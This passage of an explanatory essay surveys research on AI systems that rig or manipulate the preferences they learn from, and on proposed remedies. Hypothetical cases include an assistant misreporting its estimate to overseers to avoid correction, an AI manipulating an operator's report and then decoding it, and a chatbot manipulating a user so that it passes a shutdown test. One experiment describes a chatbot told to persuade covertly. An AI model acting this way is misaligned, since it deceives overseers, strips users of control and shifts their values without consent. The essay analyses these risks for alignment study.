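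Even the stronger condition, uninfluenceability, does not rule out a bad best policy. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same best policy, as long as the set of possible worlds is large enough. The chess process therefore has such a counterpart. It includes worlds where the coin would land one way if the agent swapped the reward functions and the other way if it didn't, and the best policy is still to swap and lose. A designer who has shown that a process is uninfluenceable still needs to check that it depends on the facts that should determine the reward function.

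### The message in the envelope

Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. They illustrate the idea with an AI that has to maximize whatever reward function someone writes on a message in an envelope. The result depends on which message the instruction refers to:

- The message someone put there an hour ago. The AI can't change it, so the process is uninfluenceable.
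- The message that will be there in an hour. The AI can write it, so the process is highly riggable.
- The message that would have been there in an hour if nobody had switched the AI on. The AI can still put its own message in the envelope, but doing so gives it no evidence about what the other message would have been. The process is uninfluenceable again.

To apply this to other cases, a designer picks a fixed default policy and works out what the original process would have taught a learner that followed it:

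P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | default policy, μ) · P(R | h), summed over every history h

Each possible world then has its own answer, or set of probabilities over answers, and the learner's real behaviour can't change these. In the grid, the default policy was to walk to the mother, so the right career was whatever she would have said. An agent that knew she would say banker went straight to the money and earned a reward of 9.9, while one that knew she would say doctor went straight to the stethoscope and earned 0.9. Neither could gain by seeking or avoiding an answer it could already predict.

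The default policy a designer chooses can determine which values the system learns. Suppose two parents disagree about their child's career, and the father favors medicine. If the default is to ask the father, the system learns that medicine is the right career. The designer must also settle a great deal in advance, because a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Even "ask a parent" needs exact definitions of "ask" and "parent", which Armstrong and colleagues leave as an open problem.

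### Three targets for Ana's assistant

Suppose a developer wants the assistant to learn how many of the stories that anger Ana to show her, on the earlier scale from 0 (none) to 10 (all). The developer could use her answer at the end of the year, her answer after reflecting with the assistant, or the answer she would have given if the assistant had never run.

Her answer at the end of the year is like the message that will be in the envelope in an hour. If a year of angry headlines would move her from 5 to 7, and a calmer selection would leave her at 5, the assistant can choose her answer by choosing the headlines. This makes the process riggable, and an assistant that earns more from angry stories has a reason to rig it.

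Adding a period of reflection doesn't solve this if the assistant controls any step that affects the result. Ana ends at 2 or at 8 depending on which of the two arguments she hears first, so an assistant that chooses the order can choose her conclusion, just as a child can choose which parent to ask when the parents disagree. The assistant would have no such power if every order led her to the same view, or if it couldn't predict where each order would lead. Its predictions improve as it gets to know her, so a more accurate model of Ana gives it more power over what she concludes.

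The assistant can't change what Ana would have said without it, however many angry headlines it shows her, so that hypothetical answer is an uninfluenceable target. But the assistant can't observe the answer and has to estimate it, and its overseers may have to rely on what it reports about the estimate. Using an uninfluenceable target doesn't prevent the assistant from distorting the estimate or the report.

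*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to build a learner that can't influence its target. One is direct learning, which treats the user's true reward function as a hidden fact and everything she does as evidence about it. As with inferring preferences from clicks, the designer has to assume how the user's behaviour relates to what she wants.

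The Boltzmann model is a common choice, but it doesn't account for a system corrupting its own evidence. If the assistant applies the model to Ana's clicks after a year of angry headlines, it may conclude that she wanted angry stories all along. Its estimate would then be wrong, even though the fact it was trying to learn hasn't changed.

The other way is the counterfactual method from the envelope example. The designer doesn't have to supply a model if the system can learn what causes people to teach it one thing or another, and if those causes work the same way whether or not the system is running. That may be realistic for a short, simple interaction. Predicting how a year of someone's life would have gone without the assistant is much harder, especially if the assistant's only records of that person come from after it started.

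In theory, a learner that can't influence its target has no reason to bias its estimate of that target. If it reasons correctly from its evidence, its expected future estimate equals its present one, so it can't plan to move the estimate in a convenient direction. This protection fails if training selects estimates for something other than accuracy, such as how easy they are to satisfy, as with the three accounts of Ana's idealized values. The estimate then becomes the target, even if the documentation still defines the target as what Ana would have said without the assistant.

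A learner that reasons correctly can still gain from more information. Everitt and colleagues note that this is often desirable, but that a system might also interrogate a user forcefully to learn more about her preferences. Such a learner may also ignore real corrections. A direct learner ignores corrections that are uninformative under its model, and a counterfactual learner may ignore corrections that the user wouldn't have made without its influence. If Ana learned about a famine through the assistant and decided for good reasons that she wanted more upsetting news, the counterfactual target might not include her decision.

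Reports to overseers are a separate problem, because reporting is one of the system's actions. Suppose the assistant wrongly estimates that Ana would have chosen 8, and its overseers would correct the estimate if they saw it. The assistant estimates that a correction would serve Ana worse, so it can score higher by reporting a 5 and continuing to act on the 8. The fixed target gives it no reason to report honestly in this case. Everitt and colleagues identify a related weakness in their guarantees, which assume that a system's reward function affects the world only through the system's actions. If other people can see the reward function, the system may have a reason to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

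### The reluctant poet

Suppose the developer somehow solved these problems and knew exactly what an idealized Ana would want. The assistant might still have a reason to change the real one. Carroll and colleagues include such a target in their model of changing preferences, under the name privileged reward. It scores every step by a single reward function, θ*, that the designer considers correct:

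Privileged reward = Σ R_θ*(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1

The paper gives Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as an example of a similar idea. The system can't change θ*, but changing the real person may be the best way to score well by it, as with the man who wanted to drink more water.

Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, although his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would come to hate the life and would score each further step of it at −10.

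If the designer privileges the ambitious Derek's preferences, the assistant's best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there, however much he comes to dislike it, whereas if the designer privileges the unhappy Derek's, the best policy is to leave him alone. Scoring the assistant by the preferences Derek would have had without it doesn't help, because he would have stayed ambitious. The assistant can't influence that target, but it would still be rewarded for turning him into someone who rejects those preferences.

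One could defend the assistant because Derek knew that poetry might make him unhappy and wanted it anyway, and people often value a friend who holds them to a hard ambition. Carroll and colleagues mark the result as undesirable but say that readers may disagree with such judgments. A designer could choose an ideal that gives more weight to how Derek's life would feel to him. That might produce better behaviour in this case, but the designer would have to foresee the problem, and the new ideal could reward some other change in him.

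When an ideal is partly about a person's state of mind, such changes are especially easy to reward. Suppose an idealized Ana would want the real Ana to feel calm about the news. The assistant could choose stories that explain events well, or it could gradually make her stop caring what happens to other people. If the ideal specifies only calm, both approaches score the same, and the second may be easier. To rule out the second, the ideal would also have to cover how Ana becomes calm, which means including her meta-preferences.

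### Distorting a report and then decoding it

A system with a fixed target may also interfere with what people say they want if it expects to work out their real preferences anyway. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) constructs an example with an AI that uses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The AI tries to satisfy a person's real preferences, which it must infer from what the person does.

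A human operator wants one of three actions, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and each is equally likely. The AI first decides whether to manipulate him. He then reports what he wants, and the AI picks an action. His report is accurate unless the AI manipulated him, in which case it shifts up by one, so that 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2, and 2 becomes 0.

The AI can undo the shift by subtracting one from the report. If he wants 0 and says 1, it does 0. With the payoffs in this example, manipulating him and decoding his report has an expected value above 2/3, compared with exactly 2/3 for leaving him alone and obeying him. An AI confident about the effect of its manipulation will therefore manipulate him, even though its only goal is to give him what he really wants.

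The plan depends on the AI being right about how manipulation affects his report. Suppose manipulation actually shifts the report down by one. If he wants 0, he says 2, and the AI subtracts one and does 1. The decoded answer is wrong every time, and the expected value falls to −2/3, below the 0 he would get by shutting the AI down. The AI could have avoided this risk by obeying him without manipulating him, because his unmanipulated report is accurate whichever way manipulation would have shifted it.

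If the AI decodes the operator's report correctly, it will appear to disobey him to anyone who compares the report with its action, even though he is getting what he originally wanted. It will also appear to disobey him if it decodes the report incorrectly, and the honest report that could have exposed the mistake no longer exists. To tell the two cases apart, an overseer would need some record of the operator's wishes from before the manipulation.

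Carey and Everitt also describe a chatbot whose user may or may not want to keep talking. The chatbot could obey her decision, or it could manipulate her into asking for the opposite of what she wants and then do the opposite of what she asks. The second policy still shuts the chatbot down whenever she would truly prefer that, so it passes a test that covers only whether the chatbot stops when it should.

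The difference appears if her values change and she now most wants the chatbot to do as she says. The policy of manipulating and inverting then has an expected value of −1, compared with 0 for shutting down. Carey and Everitt argue that a system can match a person's current values and still leave her without control if those values change. An obedient chatbot that had not interfered with her judgment would have adapted to the change without having to detect it.

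## Experiments on people who reflect with an AI's help

Several recent experiments measure how much people's values and opinions change when they think something through with a chatbot. In all of them, the researchers wrote the chatbot's instructions, and no chatbot was rewarded for the conclusions people reached. The experiments can therefore show how easily a chatbot can influence people's reflection, but not whether a system trained on an idealized-value target would learn to influence it.

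### A thinking partner that recommends nothing

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested chatbots instructed to leave every conclusion to the user. They asked 200 US adults to read three real dilemmas from Reddit and write advice for the person facing each one. All three dilemmas involved a conflict between personal interests and ties to other people. In one, a man had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where he and his partner liked living. After writing each piece of advice, participants filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

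AI played a part only in the second dilemma. 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The chatbot's instructions were to act as a "thinking partner" and not to advocate any value, recommend an action or settle the question. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma, and couldn't reply to it.

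The questionnaire, which the psychologist Shalom Schwartz helped develop, describes people with different priorities. Respondents rate how similar each person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Participants rated a different set of 19 descriptions after each dilemma, and 17 of them counted towards four groups of values:

- openness to change (O), such as independence and new experiences, with four descriptions
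- self-enhancement (E), such as success and power, with three
- conservation (C), such as security and tradition, with five
- self-transcendence (T), such as caring for others, with five

The first two groups concern a person's own interests and the last two her relations with others. Rahman and colleagues combined the average rating for each group into one score:

Personal focus = (4·O + 3·E) / 7 − (5·C + 5·T) / 10

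Suppose Ana's averages are 4.5 for openness, 3.5 for self-enhancement, 4.1 for conservation and 4.9 for self-transcendence. Her personal focus score is 4.07 − 4.5, or about −0.43, so she leans slightly towards the social side. If she then rated all three self-enhancement descriptions one step higher, her score would rise to zero.

Compared with the group that only read a text, participants' personal focus rose by 0.43 points after talking to ChatGPT, 0.38 after Claude and 0.31 after Gemini. These increases equal 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37 standard deviations (d) of the scores before anyone used AI. Exercises that psychologists design to change people's values tend to have effects of similar size. Nearly all of the shift came from participants giving more weight to their own success (self-enhancement). They didn't report caring much less about other people.

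By the next task, which nobody discussed with an AI, the differences between the chat groups and the comparison group had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. About a third of this narrowing came from the comparison group, whose personal focus rose by another 0.11 points, while the scores of those who had chatted fell by 0.20 to 0.27. People who had chatted therefore hadn't fully returned to their starting scores.

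Even a brief shift could matter to a developer trying to learn someone's idealized values. If the developer recorded Ana's values at the end of such a conversation, the record would include the shift and could still include it long after her values had changed back. Rahman and colleagues suggest also measuring values before the conversation, or again after a delay.

Asking users for their opinions of the chatbot would not have revealed the problem. Participants rated their chatbot on seven measures, including answer quality, likeability and trust. The ratings were favourable for all three chatbots, but together they explained only 7.5% of the variation in how much people shifted, which could easily be chance. Comparing participants' advice would not have helped much either, because the advice of people who had used the same chatbot did not become detectably more alike, even though it echoed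 that chatbot's wording and ideas.

The cause of the shift is less clear. Earlier studies found that commercial chatbots tend to express the priorities of rich Western societies, which put relatively more weight on autonomy and achievement. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have passed on this emphasis through which considerations they raised. But the participants who chatted also spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma and had to put their thoughts into words. If extra thought about these dilemmas makes people more sympathetic to personal ambition, any conversation partner might have had the same effect. That would also explain why the three chatbots produced such similar results.

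### A chatbot with instructions to persuade

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told a chatbot which way to push people's moral judgments. They recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performs badly at work. After rating each act, participants talked to the chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act itself, and for the other four it discussed something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

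The chatbot tried to make participants more lenient if they had rated an act above 5 and stricter if they had rated it below 5. Its instructions described it as a neutral coach and told it never to reveal which way it was pushing. It was to rely mostly on questions and comparisons, drawing attention to irreversible harm when pushing for a stricter judgment and to the pressure the wrongdoer was under when pushing for a more lenient one. Each of these considerations could belong in an honest discussion, but the chatbot chose which ones to raise in order to move the rating.

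The 47 people who completed a follow-up two weeks later gave these average ratings:

| Conversation | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot pushed for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues report that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, because the effect sizes were larger at the follow-up (for leniency, d rose from 0.83 to 1.05). But the ratings moved only slightly further, and the change was not statistically significant in either direction, so the evidence better supports a lasting effect than a growing one.

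Even the lasting effect is somewhat uncertain, because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale. Someone who rates an act 8 today may give it a 7 in two weeks without talking to anyone, because her first answer was unusually harsh. This is called regression to the mean, and here it would look like persuasion. It can't explain the immediate effect, since ratings hardly moved in the condition where people chatted about something else. By the follow-up, however, high ratings in that condition had fallen too, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take those stable ratings as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between the two conditions had narrowed, so some of the leniency they measured after two weeks would probably have appeared without the chatbot.

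Participants' ratings of how severely each wrongdoer deserved punishment changed only slightly and inconsistently. The chatbot seems to have changed judgments about particular acts more than the general moral values that the paper's title refers to.

Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them, because participants found the persuading chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that chatted about cats and dogs. This similarity makes it unlikely that many participants resented being pushed, but some may have noticed and not minded. The study doesn't report asking them directly whether they noticed.

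### Why one effect faded and the other lasted

The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect how long a shift lasts.

| | Rahman and colleagues | Teng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's instructions | Support reasoning without recommending anything | Move the rating and hide the aim |
| Comparison condition | Reading an AI text about the same dilemma | Chatting about an unrelated topic |
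| Outcome | General value priorities | How wrong particular acts are |
| Later measurement | After a new dilemma in the same session | The same acts two weeks later |
| Participants | 200 US adults | 53 young adults in Hong Kong |

The outcome measure is probably a large part of the explanation. In Hong Kong, participants judged the same eight acts again, so someone who had concluded that the manager's favouritism was understandable only had to remember that conclusion or reach it again. In the US experiment, participants moved on to a new dilemma and rated descriptions they hadn't seen before, so an effect could last only if it carried over from one problem to the next.

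But deliberate attempts to change people's general values can have longer-lasting effects. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier 30-minute exercise, without AI, that aimed to make people value helping others more and had detectable effects four weeks later. So the difference in instructions probably matters too. A chatbot that argues in one direction for five minutes gives people reasons they can recall later, while one that raises considerations on both sides may only bring some values to mind for a while.

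Two other experiments show that a chatbot's instructions affect how people's opinions shift immediately after a conversation. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), which had 83 participants, 59% changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31% after a balanced one. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), Wise, Zhou and colleagues tested subtler instructions. They asked 336 people about US defence spending before and after a conversation with one of three chatbots. All three gave the same accurate facts, but one framed them in favour of cuts, one in favour of increases, and one neutrally. On average, people's preferences moved in the direction of the framing.

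The framing sometimes backfired when it clashed with a person's politics. About a third of conservatives who talked to the chatbot favouring cuts, and more than half of liberals who talked to the one favouring increases, became firmer in their original position. An AI system would steer people this way more effectively if it had information about their values first. Neither experiment measured opinions again later, so they can't show whether directive instructions make a change last.

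The comparison conditions also affect the results. Reading about a dilemma already prompts some reflection, so the US experiment measured only what the conversation added. In Hong Kong, the comparison group talked about cats and dogs, which prompts no reflection on a manager's favouritism. Some of the change there may therefore have come from thinking about the act for five minutes, although this can't easily explain why ratings moved up or down according to the chatbot's instructions. The samples also differed in age, culture and language, and neither study can show how much that mattered. Separating these explanations would require giving both sets of instructions to similar people and measuring both kinds of outcome over the same period.

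### Reflecting before a group discussion

Political theorists have proposed using AI to help citizens work out what they think before a collective decision. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*, describe an "AI Reflector" that would draw out people's considered preferences and combine them into a summary of where the group agrees and disagrees. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested the part that helps individuals reflect.

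Their trial included 1,173 US participants in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. Before the discussion, participants read a neutral briefing, rated their support for the policy from 1 to 7, and spent seven minutes on one of three activities:

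- In the AI condition, they talked to a chatbot that asked about their reasons, their assumptions and how someone might disagree. Its instructions told it not to persuade, praise or criticize.
- In the written condition, they answered similar questions on their own.
- In the control condition, they watched an unrelated video.

Groups whose members had talked to the AI had better discussions. A language model scored each message for qualities such as how well it justified a position and how respectfully it treated counterarguments. The AI condition scored higher than the control condition (d = 0.31) and the written condition (d = 0.27). The written condition scored no better than the control. About 62% of the AI groups scored above the median control group. The benefit appeared mainly in groups whose members disagreed at the start.

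Google's Gemma 4 both guided the reflection and scored the discussions. This is a weakness because participants could have picked up phrasing that the model tends to score highly, much as people in the US value experiment echoed their chatbots when they wrote advice. Li and colleagues compared Gemma 4's scores with those of another Google model and checked a sample of 108 messages by hand. They found good agreement, so borrowed phrasing is less likely to explain the whole benefit.

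The AI also affected when people changed their minds:

| | AI | Written | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating during the seven minutes | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Moved between support, neutral and opposition in that time | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average change during the seven minutes | 0.42 points | 0.30 points | 0.24 points |
| Average change by the end of the discussion | 0.73 points | 0.76 points | 0.79 points |

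People in the AI condition changed their views more while reflecting, and those in the control condition changed theirs more during the discussion. By the end, people in all three conditions had changed their views by about the same amount. Li and colleagues conclude that the AI did not systematically steer anyone, though they warn that even a carefully neutral chatbot could do so without anyone intending it.

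The equal totals are weak evidence on this point. If the AI moved Ana from 4 to 5 when she would otherwise have moved to 3, she would move the same distance but end up on the other side. Average opinion moved in the same direction in every condition, which is more reassuring because it makes a strong push to one side of these policies unlikely. But the AI could still have pushed different people in opposite directions, as in the Hong Kong experiment, and those pushes could cancel out in the average.

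The timing matters if a developer wants to treat the results as people's idealized values. Values measured after the private reflection would include changes that many people in the control condition had not yet made, and values measured after the discussion would also reflect the influence of two strangers. The trial can't show which measurement is closer to what people would think after much longer reflection.

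### Turning a dialogue into a reward model

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) comes closest to building a model of a person's idealized values for an AI to follow. Its method uses a reflective dialogue to build an individual reward model, a program that scores an AI's behaviour, for each person. In the main study, 21 participants decided what counted as respectful behaviour in a simple game where a character gathers apples and rubbish on a grid divided into four orchards with different owners.

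The system first groups examples of the character's behaviour by similarity and shows the participant a typical one from each group. She says whether the character is being respectful and why. A language model then guesses which features she is relying on, such as whether the character stays in its own orchard, and suggests others she might consider. She explains which of these features matter to her, and can change her earlier answers.

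The system then looks for the example it is least sure about:

Uncertainty = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

The participant judges the example the model is most uncertain about and explains her answer. Uncertainty is highest, at 1, when the model gives an example equal chances of being respectful and disrespectful, and it is 0.2 when the split is 90% to 10%. The finished reward model is a language model that reads the whole dialogue and predicts whether new behaviour would count as respectful to her.

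After the dialogue, participants labelled 50 more examples, which were used to test the reward models. The models matched people's labels with 68% accuracy, compared with 59% for a version that collected judgments and explanations without the reflective dialogue. Guessing would give 50%. In a second study, nine participants judged what a self-driving car should do when every option might harm someone, and accuracy was 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it. Both studies used GPT-3.5, which was already old by 2025, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of what current models could do.

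Blair and colleagues see the improvement as evidence that reflection helps people express their values, but their interviews suggest that reflection also changed those values. They say the system's guesses and suggestions "actively shaped" how participants defined respect. Some people kept their original definition, while others refined it or adopted features that the system had proposed. This may well be good reflection, since people often have no settled view of what respect means in an unfamiliar game.

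It also makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret. Suppose Ana at first cares only whether the character stays in its own orchard. The system suggests that picking up rubbish might also matter, and she agrees. She then takes rubbish into account when she labels the test examples, and the reward model predicts this because the suggestion is in the dialogue. The model's accuracy rises partly because the suggestion changed what Ana values. Since participants labelled the examples only after the dialogue, the study can't separate this effect from a better understanding of what they already valued.

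People's own confidence in such a model isn't a reliable check on it either. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with an AI companion for a month and then examine what it had inferred about their values. Its predictions of their questionnaire answers were moderately accurate overall, but they overestimated how much people valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Yet 13 of the 20 finished the study convinced that AI can understand human values. Schwartz's scheme treats self-direction as a personal value and tradition as a social one, so the errors ran in the same direction as the shift in the US experiment. With so few participants, this may be a coincidence. If it isn't, a conversation could move a person's values and an AI's model of them the same way, and comparing the two would reveal only part of the error.

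In the apple-gathering study, the language model was not rewarded for suggesting any particular definition of respect. Blair and colleagues tested how well the reward models predicted people's labels, but did not train a system to score well on those reward models. If they had trained the language model itself to do so, it could have favoured definitions that were easy to satisfy, such as staying in one orchard without clearing up rubbish.

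## Attempts to remove the incentive and separate legitimate from illegitimate change

A developer who knows that an objective rewards changing people can penalize the change, or rewrite the objective to stop rewarding it. Both approaches need an estimate of how people would have changed anyway. The developer also has to decide which changes to allow.

### Predicting a recommender's effects before release

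*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a company forecast how a new recommender would change its users' preferences before releasing it. The company can't observe preferences, but it has records of what it offered each user and what she chose. The researchers use such records to train a neural network to estimate, from a user's history, what her preferences will be at the next step. A version of the Boltzmann model predicts her next choice from this estimate, and training corrects the network when the prediction is wrong.

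The company can then use the trained network to simulate users. To forecast how Ana's preferences might change over a year with a new recommender, the company lets that recommender pick some headlines, has the network predict which one she would open, adds the predicted click to her history, and repeats. Many such runs give a range of preferences she might end up with. The forecast is less reliable when the records lack variety. If the company has only shown Ana angry headlines, it has little evidence of how she would respond to anything else.

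A forecast doesn't settle which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define bad changes, but name a few "safe shifts" that they are willing to trust and penalize departures from them. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is the "natural" shift, which would ideally be how her preferences would develop if she could take in all the available content and choose freely from it. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so they substitute the way users change when a recommender picks items at random. The new objective adds up three scores for each item the user chooses:

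Score = value to her now + ν₁ · value to her initial self + ν₂ · value to her self after random recommendations

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the two safe shifts count, and in the experiments all three terms counted equally. Under this objective, an angry headline that Ana opens eagerly in December loses points if she would have disliked it in January.

The test of the method used simulated users who chose more predictably when they had certain preferences, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those preferences. The table shows how much users valued the recommendations over ten steps, judged by three sets of preferences.

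| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by giving users tastes for things they would initially have found worthless. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%, a large loss for a company that earns money from engagement. The loss fell to 14% when the researchers trained both versions on users simulated by the network, as a real company might have to.

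The network also overestimated how well the unpenalized recommender served users. Judged by the preferences users would have had after random recommendations, that recommender's true score was −1.09, but the network's estimate was 2.05. The network still ranked the penalized version higher, so a company could have used it to choose between the two, but not to decide whether the unpenalized one was acceptable. With real users, a company could check the network's forecasts only against clicks, because it would never learn users' true preferences.

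### Ignoring the gains from changing someone

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, leave the system able to change people but stop it from counting the gain. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate action can easily harm it. People's preferences are an example, since few would trust a company to write down which preferences its users ought to have. A path-specific objective scores an action as if the delicate part had developed along a default course:

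Score of action a = expected reward if the system takes a, but the delicate state develops as it would have under a default action

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him in and earns 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates as though the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it sees no gain in pushing him and takes the long path.

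The agent still responds to changes it didn't plan. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, it takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues tested an agent that acted at random 10% of the time. It sometimes barged the person by accident and then used the cleared path, which raised its average reward to 1.43. A penalty for barging would solve this problem more simply, but the method is meant for cases where nobody can list the harmful changes in advance.

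Ana's assistant could count today's click on an angry headline but calculate later clicks as if her tastes had followed their default course. It would then gain nothing from making her angrier. But if the headlines made her angrier anyway, it would base its next calculation on her new tastes and cater to them, just as the agent uses the path after an accidental push.

The method is therefore safe only if unplanned effects are mostly harmless, a property the researchers call stability. They compare something stable to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure but survives clumsy handling. They suggest political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face influences from many directions. The experiment in which X's algorithm moved users' opinions to the right within seven weeks is a reason to doubt this, whether or not the shift served the algorithm's objective.

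Their own simulation, which reused Krueger and colleagues' news service, has the same problem. It treated readers' interests as delicate and their loyalty to the service as fair to influence. Path-specific training slowed the drift in interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy. But interests still drifted, because the simulated readers become more interested in whatever they see, and even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat.

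The score is also hard to calculate. A developer has to combine the world as the headline would change it with Ana's tastes as they would have been without the headline. No experiment can produce both at once, so beyond a single step the developer has to rely on a simulation and its assumptions.

### Objectives that often permit only inaction

In their 2024 work on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues write several of these ideas as objectives in their model of changing preferences. Natural-shifts reward scores each step by the preferences the person would probably have had by then without the system:

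Natural-shifts reward = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. If Ana would have become interested in foreign news by summer anyway, the assistant can serve that interest, which it could not do under initial reward. But it gets no credit for satisfying a good interest that only it could have given her. It can still gain by changing her, as Derek's assistant does when it turns him into an unhappy poet.

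One of the researchers behind the 2022 simulation defends this standard in a comment on Nora Ammann's essay *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, arguing that judging a system by people's counterfactual preferences at least guarantees that its effects won't be arbitrarily bad. This may hold by the preferences Derek would have had, but by his actual preferences he loses 10 points with every further step as a poet, without limit.

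Constrained real-time reward rules out influence directly. The system serves the person's current preferences as well as it can, but may use only policies that leave the course of those preferences unchanged:

Maximize E[Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)] subject to P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) = P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop)

This rule is extremely strict because the cognitive state θ includes beliefs and moods, so a headline that informed Ana or cheered her up could break it. In all five of the paper's main examples, the best policy under this objective is to do nothing.

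Another proposal allows influence if every version of the person accepts the policy that causes it. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ the person could have

where EU_θ(π) is the total reward expected from π when θ scores every step. Doing nothing always passes this test. The full objective, ParetoUD, therefore also requires that no other passing policy be better for one version of the person and at least as good for all the others.

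Suppose, with invented scores, that Ana could become calm, angry or bored.

| Feed | Calm Ana | Angry Ana | Bored Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feed (doing nothing) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Long investigations | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Outrage | 1 | 9 | 6 |

If Ana could only become calm or angry, ParetoUD would choose the investigations, since both versions of her prefer them to the ordinary feed. If she could also become bored, the bored Ana would veto the investigations and the calm Ana would veto the outrage, leaving only the ordinary feed. Each further version of Ana adds a possible veto. For Bob, two versions are enough to rule out the conspiracy content, because the natural Bob loses 110 points whenever the system shows it instead of doing nothing.

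ParetoUD recommends doing nothing in four of the five examples. The exception is the man who wants to drink more water. ParetoUD allows the system to make him anxious about dehydration because every version of him rates this at least as highly as doing nothing. Yet he ends up less satisfied, judged by his new standard, than he was when judged by his old one. The rule doesn't prevent this because it doesn't compare satisfaction between versions.

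Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative, and suggest that if no action is good for every version of a person, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. *Constructive Alignment* objects that the rule would probably recommend inaction in most real situations, and that designers need a way to evaluate preference changes. The objection is strong in the case of a tutor, because the least motivated pupils might veto every lesson.

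### What counts as doing nothing

Each of these methods needs a baseline, and often none is obvious. A news assistant that did nothing would show no news, and Ana would get her news elsewhere, perhaps from an app with its own effects on her. A random feed is easier to simulate but is unlike anything people use. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, because a recommender that ranked stories by readers' votes would show it by default. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

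The choice of baseline can change whether the assistant appears to have raised or lowered a user's appetite for angry stories. Suppose a year with the assistant leaves Ana at 7 on the earlier scale of how many angry stories she wants. Compared with a random feed that would have left her at 5, the assistant has raised her score by 2 points. Compared with a rival app that would have left her at 8, it has lowered her score by 1. A company that picks its own baseline therefore has a reason to pick the rival app.

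Farquhar and colleagues add that the baseline must not depend on what the system does, or the incentive to influence people returns. They suggest setting it by simulating a policy that the designer trusts, writing a rule for how preferences usually develop, or holding preferences fixed at their present state. In the news simulation, all three methods reduced drift by similar amounts, though the simulated policy reduced it slightly more than the others.

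Even an accurate prediction of how a person's preferences would develop without the system may be a poor standard. *Constructive Alignment* points out that when those preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination, leaving them alone preserves the harm. It suggests that the right comparison depends on the setting, so educational software, for example, might be compared with a human tutor.

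### Why the same model fits education and manipulation

Bob's and Diana's cases have identical payoffs, so constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, which protect Bob from the conspiracy content, also leave Diana on her couch. Carroll and colleagues note that a designer could choose a different objective for each case, but couldn't do this for a system that might encounter either one.

One reply is that the model leaves out relevant facts. A fuller description might include that Diana hired the trainer, or that the conspiracy content is false. The researchers accept this in principle but doubt that designers could collect everything relevant, let alone find one rule that handles every hobby, friendship and political view a system might affect. The missing facts mostly concern how a change comes about and what the person thinks of it, and several proposals try to use these facts directly.

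### Asking people which changes they want

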